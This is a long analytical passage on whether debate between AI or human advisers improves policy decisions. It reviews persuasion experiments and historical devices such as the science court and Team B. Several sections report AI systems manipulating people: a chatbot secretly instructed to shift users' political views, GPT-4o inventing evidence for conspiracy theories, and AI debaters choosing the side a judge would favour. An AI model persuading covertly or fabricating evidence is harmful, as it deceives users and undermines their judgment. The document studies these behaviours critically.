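In these experiments, as in consultancy, only the listener answered the persuader, and the listener usually knew less. The results are therefore a poor guide to what would happen with an opponent present. An opponent could have picked the weakest of the 37 claims and shown what was wrong with it. But a human opponent would have had trouble keeping up, since even the coached debaters made only about one checkable claim for every eight from an AI system at full speed. A leader who hears an official argue against an AI system would need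 to hold both to the same word limit.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

A laboratory experiment guarantees the persuader an audience. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that getting people's attention is the hard part in real life, and that no one can be persuaded without it.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, using a chatbot they built to resemble popular commercial ones. They recruited registered voters in three American states, gave them four weeks to get used to the chatbot, and then divided 3,160 of them into three groups. The first group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The second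 group used an ordinary chatbot. The third group did too, but at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's opinions vary. One open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a hypothetical vote. The open conversation shifted 21% of votes, while hidden persuasion shifted about 1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

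One reason is that the chatbot seldom had an opening. It mentioned a basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never saw it do so. This was despite the researchers choosing a subject related to work and money, and adding news stories and suggested topics to make it come up more often. When the chatbot did mention a basic income, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But rarity doesn't explain everything, because the third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, and were no more persuaded.

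Timing probably explains some of the gap too. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, whereas people in the hidden group might have last read about a basic income weeks before the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of that survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations, though these people differed from the others in what they chose to talk about. Hackenburg and colleagues measured directly how persuasion fades. When they questioned 2,782 of their listeners again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Most laboratory figures therefore reflect opinion change at its peak, so they are less relevant to a voter with months until an election than to a leader who decides at the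 end of the meeting.

The field experiment is reassuring about ordinary users, few of whom discuss politics with a chatbot, but much less so about a head of government, who gives an AI system a chance to influence them every time they ask it about policy. In a side experiment on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions to present it favourably to some of them. Those people's views became more favourable by 0.168 standard deviations, and most of the change remained three weeks later. A leader who asks for advice is in a similar position to these people, but also has staff and firm opinions. Velez and colleagues note that the most politically engaged people tend to be the hardest to persuade.

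Hidden persuasion also had a drawback for anyone who might attempt it, because users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. They had no way of knowing which opinions it was meant to change, but an outside auditor could have found out by asking both versions the same questions.

### Moving belief in either direction

Conspiracy theories fall between factual questions and political ones. People argue about them as they argue about politics, but most are false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An automated fact-check rated 91% of these theories false and 2% true. An AI system then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after.

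In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against one. The ordinary version raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. The difference between the two directions was not statistically significant for either version. Someone who saw only the size of these changes could not have told which participants had moved towards the truth.

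One participant thought there was a 49% chance that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence, the participant's estimate rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after a second conversation, in which GPT-4o corrected the false claims. After corrections, participants in the first experiment whose belief had risen also ended up, on average, about six points below where they started.

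These corrections are the closest the study comes to a debate, because one AI system was answering another. They show that people who have heard a persuasive falsehood can still respond to a rebuttal. But the correcting system had the last word, and participants had just learned that the earlier one had misled them. Someone hearing two advisers disagree about a policy would not have been told that one of them was misleading.

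One difference favoured the truth. When the AI argued against a theory, 16% of participants in the first experiment moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for one. In the fourth experiment, there was a larger difference in what people were willing to say in public. After hearing the case against a theory, far fewer participants said they would share a post supporting it. Hearing the case for a theory had little effect on sharing, even though private belief changed by about as much in both cases. Whether truth appears to have an advantage therefore depends on what is measured.

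As a simple remedy, Costello and colleagues also told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against a theory, but raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued for one. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to support the theory, it failed to, often arguing against the theory once it had begun presenting facts. In the other 85%, it still raised belief by about two-thirds as much as it had without the instruction.

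It did this largely with true statements. A person or an AI system can make a false theory sound plausible by listing suspicious facts and leaving out the innocent explanations. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for a theory raised belief by more than ten points in each of the first two experiments and by about five under the truth instruction. Barnes and Christiano had run into the same problem in their debates about the ice cube.

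The instruction to be truthful weakened the false side because most of the evidence was against it. In a debate on basic income, an advocate and an opponent could each fill 14 minutes with accurate claims. Telling both to be truthful would still help by removing invented figures, but it would not remove the bias in what each chose to mention. The instruction might also have less effect on some models than on GPT-4o. When the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points, while GPT-5.2 mostly refused to support them and lowered belief by 14 points. A leader would have to test the particular system and retest it after each update.

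### Arguments from both sides

An opponent could supply the facts that a lone persuader leaves out. Without an answer key, however, it is hard to tell whether the judge has used them well.

In *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 20 experienced debaters faced Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, in 100 six-turn debates. The debates were Oxford-style, with one side supporting a motion and the other opposing it. Five people rated each transcript without knowing who had written it. The AI won 51.2% of the time. With 500 ratings, that is indistinguishable from an even contest. The AI ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score, and usually scored higher than the humans for clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same for originality, evidence and how convincing it was. Newer models would probably do better.

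The raters' own opinions tended to move towards the side they had picked as the winner, whether that side was human or AI. A good case may have persuaded them, or they may have voted for the side they were already coming to prefer. Either way, the vote doesn't show that the winning policy was better. If a coin toss assigned the sides and the more skilful debater always won, a leader who followed the verdict would be choosing policy at random.

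To see how much of a verdict is due to the debaters' skill, researchers could have them swap sides, as Khan and colleagues did, and argue again before different judges. If the same debater wins both times, the judges are responding mainly to the debater. A repeat win for the same side means the judges are responding to something about the case, although that could be a prejudice they all share.

Debaters, like judges, can have opinions on the question. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied whether debaters argue better for positions they already hold. From 300 moral dilemmas and disputed questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity, they kept the 145 on which all four AI models gave consistent answers when the questions were reworded. They treated those answers as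 the models' beliefs. Each model then read a description of a judge who probably disagreed with it and chose a side to defend. The models tended to choose the side the judge would probably favor.

The real judge was another AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, instructed to be objective. When debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker had an advantage. Debaters won more often when they defended a position they already held, but when another AI model compared pairs of arguments by the same debater, it rated the ones that went against the debater's belief higher, especially for clarity and relevance.

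Carro and colleagues argue that the debaters' success with their own beliefs supports the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Another possible explanation is that AI models trained on similar material have similar opinions, so the judge already leaned towards the side the debater believed. No people judged these debates, and people who disagree with the models might have reached different verdicts. Even if sincere debaters do have an advantage, a sincere adviser can be wrong. The models' choice of sides is the more practical warning, because an adviser who knows what the leader thinks may recommend whatever the leader will most readily accept.

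In *Argumentative Experience*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed people a debate among several AI personas on controversial topics and compared it with a system that retrieved material for two opposing positions. They tracked readers' eye movements and opinions. The debate didn't significantly increase the attention people paid to opposing views or shift their existing beliefs, although it did reduce the bias associated with some readers' habits of thinking. The topics had no answer key like the one Rahman and colleagues had for COVID-19, so it is impossible to say whether the readers should have changed their minds.

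Political scientists studied the effect of hearing both sides long before AI systems could argue. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) tested frames, ways of presenting an issue that emphasize one consideration over others. For example, a limit on building at the edge of a city can be presented as an issue of saving open land or of housing prices. They tested adults and college students on two issues, urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Competition between frames changed their influence on opinion but did not eliminate it. The quality of a frame mattered more than how often people heard it.

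This need not conflict with the finding that AI systems persuade by making more claims. Repeating one frame is different from adding 30 new claims, and a persuader who makes more claims has more chances to hit on one that matters to the listener. The older experiments are still a useful caution about debate. Both frames in the building dispute can be accurate, so neither side has a false claim for the other to expose. The leader still has to decide how much open land is worth in higher rents, and a debater who makes one consideration more vivid can influence that decision without making a mistake an opponent could point out.

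### Two AI systems and one policy

No study from 2026 seems to have had people judge two AI systems arguing about a policy that has no answer key. In the COVID-19 and technology experiments, people judged two AI systems, but on factual claims. Belluzzo and colleagues used human raters and open political questions, but put an AI system against people. Whether debate between AI systems improves people's judgment of a contested policy is therefore untested, and the large effects of a single persuader don't answer that question.

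An experiment of this kind would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could recruit 200 supporters and 200 opponents of a basic income. Half of each group would read a debate between two copies of the same model, and the other half would read one copy's argument for an assigned side. The researchers could check every factual claim and ask participants for their views again six months later. They could also ask each participant for the best argument against their own view, which would show whether the debate had taught them anything about the other side.

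If supporters and opponents ended up closer together after the debate, they might have learned the same relevant facts, or the same trick might have misled both. The researchers could investigate without an answer key by changing things that ought not to matter, such as the speaking order, the length of one side's statements, or which copy of the model argued which side. If the verdict changed as a result, it would be unreliable.

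Passing all of these tests would be weaker evidence. Judges can give the same verdict in every version of a debate because they share a false assumption that neither debater questions. Without an answer key, an experiment can show that a way of judging policies is bad, but it can't show that a consistent one is right.

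## Opposed advisers in government

Long before AI systems could argue, American officials and scholars tried setting human advisers against each other or proposed ways to do it. Nobody had verified answers to check the advice against at the time, but some advisers made forecasts that could later be compared with events.

### The science court

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an Institution for Scientific Judgment, which journalists later called the science court. He wanted it for public decisions that couldn't wait until scientists agreed. As Jurs (2010) recounts in *Science Court*, Kantrowitz distrusted advisory committees because their members often had fixed ideas and little accountability to the public. Under his plan, a hearing would deal only with scientific facts and leave moral and political questions to others. The judges would not argue for either side and would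 publish their findings. In 1975 he added cross-examination and a standing group of judges.

The sociologist Allan Mazur, who had independently reached much the same idea, illustrated the division between facts and values with an example. The judges could say whether a certain dose of radiation would cause a certain number of cancers, but not whether that number was acceptable in return for the electricity.

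President Gerald Ford's administration set up a task force on the idea in 1976, with Kantrowitz as chair and Mazur as a member. Under its design, the two sides would first establish which facts they both accepted. Advocates would then argue about the remaining claims and cross-examine each other before a panel of scientists, while a referee kept order. The judges would come from neighbouring fields, because specialists in the disputed field might already have taken a side. They would rule on the contested claims where they could and suggest research where they couldn't. The task force hoped to provide a defensible technical basis for urgent decisions, but had "no illusions that this procedure will arrive at the truth" (quoted in Field, 2000, *Pursuing Transparency Through Science Courts*).

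About 250 people discussed the plan at a meeting in Leesburg, Virginia, that September, and by January the leaders of 28 scientific organizations had endorsed a trial. That month Jimmy Carter replaced Ford as president, and the new administration did not pursue the plan. The governor of Minnesota suggested a science court for a dispute over a high-voltage power line, but the two sides never agreed to hold one. Kantrowitz said the procedure, or the threat of it, had helped in two other cases, one on routine X-ray screening for breast cancer in women under 50 and one on designs for fusion reactors. He also found that candidates would readily promise a science court but, once elected, did not want anything that limited how they could state the facts.

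The only other trials were small, mostly at universities. *The Science Court* (Mazur, 1993) describes one about whether the electromagnetic fields around power lines were dangerous. Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, who thought they were, gave Mazur a list of factual claims. Their opponents replied that the claims were too vague to test. Becker and Marino rewrote the list, and their opponents thought most of the new version was much better. The two groups had been on opposite sides for three years with almost no direct contact.

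Kantrowitz ran similar hearings on the chemical leaks at Love Canal, in New York State, and on the "Star Wars" missile defence plan. In all of these trials, the experts disagreed about fewer facts than they had thought, and nobody could settle the disputes that remained, usually because the data did not exist. Mazur concluded that the court did not need judges. A referee could help the two sides write one list of facts they agreed on and another of facts they disputed. A leader could ask two opposed advisers for the same lists before a meeting, with almost no effort.

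Mazur also noticed that the side losing the political fight always wanted to take part, while the winning side had to be persuaded. A head of government, unlike a science court, can order both advisers to attend.

### Whether facts and values come apart

Critics attacked nearly every part of the proposal. Some feared that a court's rulings would silence scientists with minority views. Others thought that anyone competent to judge a dispute would already have an opinion on it. The longest-lasting objection was that facts and values can't be separated. Barry Casper argued that somebody has to choose which questions the court hears, and that this choice depends on political values. A 1993 federal review of regulation cited doubts about separating science from policy as the main reason the idea had died.

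In *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, Mazur, Marino and Becker (1981) replied that facts and values don't have to be separated completely. A value that everybody shares does no harm in a statement of fact, so the referee only has to remove explicit claims about what ought to be done. Mazur later reported that this had never caused a serious problem in the trials.

That answers only part of Casper's objection. The trials show that people can ask whether a power line harms health without saying whether the company should build it, but not that health was the right question to ask. A hearing on electromagnetic fields does nothing for a farmer who mainly objects to the company taking his land, and afterwards everybody may treat the dispute as one about health. A leader who asks advisers to debate only the facts should therefore decide separately which facts matter, and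 ask the people affected what is missing.

### Multiple advocacy

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, the political scientist Alexander George (1972) proposed turning the existing conflicts between government departments into a balanced debate about the policy itself in front of the president. The advocates would come from different parts of the government, or from outside it if nobody inside supported an option worth hearing.

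George thought debate among opposed advisers would work only under certain conditions. The advocates had to cover the range of serious options. They needed comparable resources, including competence, information and staff, or somebody had to make up the difference. Otherwise a department with 500 analysts will usually look better prepared than one with five, regardless of which is right. The president's office had to watch for failures in the process and correct them before they affected the decision. There also had to be enough time for the debate.

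Much of this work falls to one official, whom George called the custodian. In *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, Moens identifies that official as the president's national security adviser. The custodian should manage the debate without trying to win it, which is difficult for an adviser who has strong views and sees the president every day.

One reply was that the custodian may lack the power to do the job. George cited Robert Cutler, President Dwight Eisenhower's special assistant, as someone with a well-defined role of this kind. But Cutler seems to have had much less influence than a custodian would need to make powerful cabinet members follow the rules. The condition of comparable resources is also hard to meet, because somebody has to measure the advocates' advantages before evening them out, and scholars in the 1970s could do little more than list them.

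Thirty years later, George and Eric Stern reviewed the evidence in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002). They concluded that practices associated with multiple advocacy had helped uncover avoidable errors, but that governments' uneven use of them made them hard to evaluate. George was also assessing his own proposal. Even when historians can see that a president ignored a warning, they can't rerun the decision with a better debate. Presidents who welcome open argument may also differ from others in ways that affect the result.

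### Team B

In 1976 the American government ran something closer to an experiment. Each year its intelligence agencies produced a joint estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, thought these estimates understated the Soviet threat and wanted outsiders to write a competing analysis from the same secret data. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, resisted, but his successor, George Bush, agreed.

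The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that there were three outside panels. One studied Soviet low-altitude air defences, and another studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives and became known as Team B. It concluded that within ten years Soviet leaders might well expect enough military superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly.

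The advisory board had some reason to complain. In 1964 the official analysts expected the Soviet Union to have between 400 and 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. According to the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history by Raymond Garthoff, the analysts had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders would be satisfied with just enough missiles to deter an attack, and perhaps fewer than the United States had.

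Team B had little direct effect on the official estimates. A newspaper reported that it had reversed the 1976 estimate, but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called this incorrect in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). Garthoff found that Team B made some CIA statements about Soviet aims more cautious and encouraged the military intelligence chiefs who already agreed with it.

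Team B had more influence on the public argument. Somebody leaked its conclusions to the press, and in 1978 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan wrote that its view of Soviet intentions had gone "from heresy to respectability". Soviet forces were growing at the same time, so Team B can't have been the only cause of that change.

The Team B exercise met few of George's conditions. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that Team B's members represented only one part of the range of expert opinion, which settled the outcome in advance. The agencies sent fairly junior analysts to debate prestigious and articulate outsiders, and nobody supervised Team B closely. The two technical panels did better, and their members and the official analysts learned from each other, perhaps because a missile's accuracy is a narrower question than a government's intentions.

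Moynihan argued that the exercise was meant to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to choose members who disagreed with them. Senator Gary Hart saw the exercise as a political effort to make the official estimate gloomier. He pointed out that the agencies could already record dissents, and often did. In the 1976 estimate, the military services took a gloomier view than the main text, and the State Department took a milder one.

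### When the evidence arrived

The committee did not try to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody can assess the quality of two opposed estimates without asking which is more accurate. He was right in principle, but most of the evidence needed to answer that question did not yet exist in 1978.

| Question | Estimate | Later evidence | Year it was available |
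|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in Soviet military spending after 1976 | 4–5% a year (official) | About 2% a year | 1982 |
| Accuracy of the newest Soviet missiles | Too high (Team B, and official from 1977 to 1980) | Less accurate | 1983 |
| Backfire bombers in service by 1984 | 500 (Team B) | 235 | 1984 |
| Whether Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war | Disputed | No sign that they did | Never fully settled |

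The answers that can be counted therefore took six to eight years to arrive. The CIA did not review its whole record on these forces until 1989, shortly before the Soviet Union collapsed. That was 13 years after the exercise, and Ford and Carter had long since left office.

Garthoff judges that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the 1976 estimate were wrong, and that its corrections on specific points always made the threat look larger. Team B expected a mobile missile defence system that the Soviet Union never fielded. It also found it ominous that American intelligence had no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound. Finding evidence would have been a bad sign too, so neither result could have counted against Team B's view.

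Garthoff was writing for the CIA, whose estimates Team B had attacked, but anyone can check the number of bombers. Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with identifying bad habits in intelligence analysis, such as examining each Soviet weapons programme in isolation. Garthoff himself describes a similar fault, assuming that Soviet planners had American priorities. Team B could have been right about why the earlier forecasts failed and still have produced worse ones.

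The official analysts often made mistakes in the same direction. Even their lowest forecast of Soviet warheads was too high in every year from 1978 to 1985. A leader who assumed in 1979 that the truth about missile accuracy lay between the two teams' estimates would still have overestimated the danger. With only two sets of advisers, a leader may never hear the correct answer. Garthoff thinks the government needed a more imaginative "Team C".

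### Devil's advocates in the laboratory

Experiments on group decisions can give an answer much sooner. Since the 1970s, management researchers have compared several ways of building disagreement into a decision. In devil's advocacy, somebody criticizes a proposed plan without having to offer another. In dialectical inquiry, somebody prepares a rival plan from opposite assumptions, and the group debates the two. They have also tested both against consensus, in which the group talks until everyone can accept a plan, and an expert approach, in which decision makers receive a single, unchallenged recommendation.

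In much of the early research, participants used several clues to predict a number, such as a company's sales. The experimenters decided in advance how the clues related to the number, so they could measure how far off each prediction was. Schweiger and Finger (1984) called the findings from this and other tasks equivocal, and their own results suggested that the order in which people heard the material might matter. Cosier found no significant overall difference between devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry.

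In later experiments, researchers gave groups a business case and asked for a strategy. Because a strategy has no correct answer, they relied on ratings of its quality. In a laboratory study by Schweiger and others, groups using dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy made better recommendations than consensus groups, and based them on better assumptions. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) reports that both methods also led to better decisions among fast-rising middle managers.

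According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who didn't. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, write that past research found both techniques better than expert advice without conflict. Such advice is a weak baseline, much like consultancy in the debate experiments. The size of the benefit is also hard to apply to a leader's decisions, because a smaller error in predicting sales or a higher rating for a business plan can't be converted into how much more often a leader would be right.

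Disagreement can improve decisions even when nobody stages it. De Dreu and Weingart cite research in which teams made better decisions when their members had preferred different options before the discussion. They also cite work showing that advisers are more valuable as a group when their recommendations are not closely correlated. For example, suppose two forecasters are each typically off by 10%. Averaging their forecasts leaves the error at 10% if they always make the same mistake, but typically reduces it to about 7% if their mistakes are independent.

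But the benefit disappears quickly as the conflict becomes more intense, according to De Dreu and Weingart. The laboratory groups seldom had anything at stake beyond the exercise, while ministers may be defending their budgets or careers. Even in Schweiger's laboratory study, the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to keep working together, although their recommendations were worse. A leader who chooses how to take advice based on how well meetings go may therefore choose a method that produces worse recommendations.

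## Whether the accuracy gains carry over to policy advice

There is too little evidence about opposed human advisers to show how often they lead a government to the right decision. Experiments with human judges have measured how often the judges reach the right answer, but their job was easier than a leader's in several ways.

| Question | Answer key | Two options | One side right | Checked evidence | Judge had no prior view | Judge had no stake |
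|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics puzzles | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Hidden stories, human debaters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden stories, AI debaters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 claims | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| New technologies | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Detective puzzles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
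| A leader's policy question | For some parts | Rarely | Not always | Sometimes | Rarely | No |

Evidence counts as checked here if the judge knew that software or a neutral person had verified it. The AI systems in the COVID-19 study had sources to cite, and the debaters in the detective puzzles could not invent facts, but this is weaker protection than verification. Some judges earned a bonus for a correct verdict, but unlike a minister who has already closed schools, none had a budget or reputation that depended on which answer was correct.

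Michael and colleagues wrote that their result might not carry over, because debate might behave differently on "political, ethical, or otherwise ideologically-charged issues" and on questions that draw on far more knowledge than a short story contains. Debaters might also know something too complicated for the judge to follow, in which case even the best arguments on both sides would end in stalemate. The researchers hoped that the judge would then at least report being unsure.

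Michael and colleagues also raise the problem of ambiguous questions. Their judges had to pick the answer that the question's author had marked as correct, so when a question was ambiguous, debaters and judges could consider what the author meant. When a leader asks whether to close schools, there is no such author, and a good answer depends on the leader's own situation and goals, which a debater has to know, guess or ask about. Michael and colleagues warn that a debater could use this ambiguity to persuade the judge to accept a framing that leads to an answer against the judge's interests. For example, a minister who accepts an adviser's framing that the question is how to protect hospitals will probably favour closing schools before considering the effect on pupils.

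### The argument for transfer

There is still a reasonable argument that debate should help. Policy questions contain factual parts, debate improves people's judgment of facts, and people who judge the facts better make better decisions. Any one of these claims could be false even if the other two are true.

Suppose a minister must decide whether to close a city's schools for six weeks during an epidemic. The advice depends on four factual questions: whether the virus spreads much faster in schools than elsewhere, whether children will mix anyway if schools close, whether hospitals will run out of beds if schools stay open, and whether pupils will learn much at home.

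Many policy disputes have factual parts like these. In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that trustworthy AI advisers could have improved decisions at every stage of the COVID-19 pandemic, from the first hospital cases to school closures. He also argued that people often bundle factual claims with claims about values. For example, opponents of letting women into a profession used to say that women did not want to enter it, which, if true, would have made the ban pointless.

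Many factual questions that matter to a policy have answers that can never be checked. For example, nobody can confirm whether closing the schools would save 200 lives, because a city can only close them or keep them open, and nobody will see both outcomes. Researchers can compare cities that chose differently, but those cities will differ in other ways too.

A judge also needs evidence to check the debaters' claims against. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, give the example of two debaters who see a coin land while the judge does not. Nothing they say can help the judge, who has no way to test it. A dispute over what a foreign ruler privately intends may be similar. The school question is more promising, since somebody can look up infection counts and hospital records.

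### How well judges would do on the facts

Judges who heard human debaters argue about stories reached 84% accuracy, which is probably too optimistic an estimate for the minister. Judges of the COVID-19 claims, which are much closer to the minister's questions, finished at 70%, and they were judging findings that scientists had already published. At least two of the minister's four facts are forecasts, which no judges in the table's experiments had to assess.

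In 2019, Irving and Askell asked whether people who judge well in one subject also judge well in another. They distinguish this skill from expertise, which often fails to carry over to other subjects. Someone who knows nothing about viruses might still be good at noticing that an adviser has dodged a question. If that skill does not carry over, they argue, researchers will have little reason to trust debate on questions that have no answer key. No experiment seems to have tested the same judges on debates about stories and then on debates about policy.

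A finding that one form of debate leads to more accurate judgments than another might hold for new subjects, even though a finding that judges reach 90% accuracy may not. The experiments with human judges give this some support. Final accuracy was higher after debate than after coin-toss consultancy for stories, COVID-19 claims and new technologies, although the difference was not always statistically significant and GPT-4's debates in 2023 were an exception. A minister could reasonably use such results to choose a format for hearing advice, but they are a poor guide to how likely the resulting verdict is to be correct.

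The minister also does not have to judge the facts. Irving and Askell compare judging with forecasting, where some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals, did so for years, and improved with practice. They hoped to find or train "superjudges" in the same way. Voters do not choose leaders for their skill at judging, so a government might do better to find officials who have that skill, let them judge the factual disputes, and leave the final choice to the minister.

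### From four facts to one decision

If the minister judges each of the four facts with 84% accuracy and the errors are independent, all four verdicts will be right about half the time (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50). With the 74% accuracy that judges reached in human consultancy, the figure would be 30%. Debate therefore improves the chance of getting all four right by about 20 percentage points, compared with 10 points for a single fact. With the 70% accuracy from the COVID-19 study, the chance of getting all four right would be 24%. To have a 90% chance, the minister would need about 97% accuracy on each fact.

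The minister's errors may not be independent. If a single blind spot caused all of them, the minister would be right on all four verdicts 84% of the time and wrong on all four 16% of the time. Independent errors would give the same average number of right verdicts, but the minister would almost never be wrong on all four.

Some wrong verdicts will not change a policy decision, and some right ones will make it worse because other errors remain. Suppose a minister is deciding whether to close schools and values one life as much as 100 pupil-months, where a pupil-month is one month of learning for one pupil. Closure would actually save 200 lives, worth 20,000 pupil-months to the minister, but lose 30,000 pupil-months, so the schools should stay open. The minister wrongly believes that closure would save 400 lives, worth 40,000 pupil-months, and lose 50,000, and so keeps them open. If a debate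 then corrects the estimate of lost learning but not the estimate of lives saved, the minister will weigh 40,000 against 30,000 and close the schools, which is the wrong decision by the minister's own values.

This happened because two mistakes had cancelled each other out. Someone who holds sensible probabilities and uses them consistently can expect accurate information to help on average, but someone with a confident false belief cannot count on this. A leader who can hold only one debate should therefore be careful about picking the subject that is easiest to argue about.

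Suppose the debates go perfectly, and everybody agrees that the closure would save 200 lives and set 100,000 pupils back about nine days each, or 30,000 pupil-months in total. That is 150 pupil-months per life saved, so the minister should close the schools only if a life is worth more than that, and there is no answer key for that judgement. Even this comparison simplifies the choice, since the people who would die may be mostly old, and the pupils who fall furthest behind may be mostly poor.

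The break-even figure is still useful because it shows which factual disputes matter. If the experts can only say that the closure would save between 100 and 300 lives, the figure ranges from 300 pupil-months per life down to 100. A minister who would give up 500 pupil-months to save a life should close the schools in either case, and can skip the debate about how many lives are at stake. A minister who would give up only 200 needs that debate, because the right decision depends on the number of lives.

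### What would make a value judgment right

One reply is to ask the judge which answer is better instead of which is true. Barnes and Christiano made that change for their physics debates. Irving and Askell favour the same kind of question for teaching AI systems what people want, arguing that people often cannot state the rules behind their values but can say which of two outcomes is worse. Such a question is meant to cover both facts and values, so an adviser could argue both that the hospitals are filling up and that saving a grandparent's life is worth losing nine days of lessons.

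This makes the debate fit the decision, but the judge's verdict is then a choice, and experimenters have no correct answer to score it against. The accuracy gains in debates about stories and COVID-19 claims are not evidence that debate improves such choices.

It also matters whose values the verdict reflects. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), an article on how the law should govern official use of AI, argues that trade-offs between values need democratic approval, which no technical system can supply, however capable. An AI system that appears to settle them risks "values laundering", in which a political choice passes for a neutral calculation. The article would have AI clarify what the government is deciding and leave the decision to people. By that standard, an AI adviser should give the minister the figure of 150 pupil-months without recommending a decision.

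Irving and Askell propose a standard by which a value judgment could still be mistaken. The right answer is the one the judge would give after learning of their own biases, with all the world's knowledge available and as much time to think as they needed. Philosophers call this state reflective equilibrium. By this standard, a minister who closes the schools in a panic but would reject that decision after thinking it through has made a mistake, even if the minister had every fact right.

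But nobody can observe this better-informed minister. Irving and Askell accept that people may not have a consistent set of values even once their errors are removed, and they expect people and cultures to keep disagreeing even after unlimited thought. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael says that the ideal self whose guidance AI developers would like "simply doesn't exist". Michael suggests a more modest test, in which a person works out what they want with an AI system's help and then says whether their new account of their goals is better than the old one, but concedes that the person could be manipulated into saying yes.

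When people still disagree on a question, Irving and Askell suggest the safe fallback of doing nothing for now and gathering more information. They admit that this doesn't work when time is short, as when a car's brakes fail and the driver must swerve left or right. An epidemic poses the same problem more slowly. If infections double every week, a minister who takes two weeks to reflect will face four times as many. Doing nothing also means keeping the schools open, which is one of the two answers under debate.

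### When both debaters are wrong in the same way

Experimenters often have two copies of one AI model argue against each other. This avoids a familiar complaint about courts. Michael and colleagues discuss critics who say that trials reward the lawyer with more skill and more tricks, that prosecutors usually have more money than the defence, and that each side can surprise the other with evidence it has withheld. In some other legal systems, a neutral magistrate investigates instead. Michael and colleagues reply that an AI magistrate would have to be honest to begin with, and that making AI systems honest is the problem debate is supposed to solve.

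Copies of one model are equally skilled, but they share the same blind spots. If the model is wrong about how children spread a virus, the copy arguing against the closure may miss the best objection, and the copy arguing for the closure is unlikely to raise it. Political leanings could have the same effect. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites research in which most commercial models leaned left on tests of political orientation. Those tests were abstract quizzes, and nearly all such research was in English and centred on the United States, so it is hard to say how much the leaning would affect advice on a particular bill.

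Shulman proposes that people with opposed politics build or audit their own AI systems and see where the systems agree. Geologists of every religion agree about the age of the dinosaurs, and outsiders can take that as a sign that the method works. Agreement between systems that rival parties control would be better evidence than agreement between two copies of the same system. But if the parties trained their systems on much the same text, the systems could make the same errors.

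The right answer may also be one that neither side defends. Perhaps closing only the secondary schools would save most of the lives that a full closure would, with half the lost learning. In an experiment with two options, one of them correct, a judge who rules out the wrong answer has found the right one, but a minister who decides that a six-week closure is a mistake still doesn't know whether a three-week closure would be. Michael says that researchers have paid too little attention to how a judge should choose between two wrong answers. A minister can at least ask both advisers to name the best option that neither has defended.

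### Honest arguments with a hidden aim

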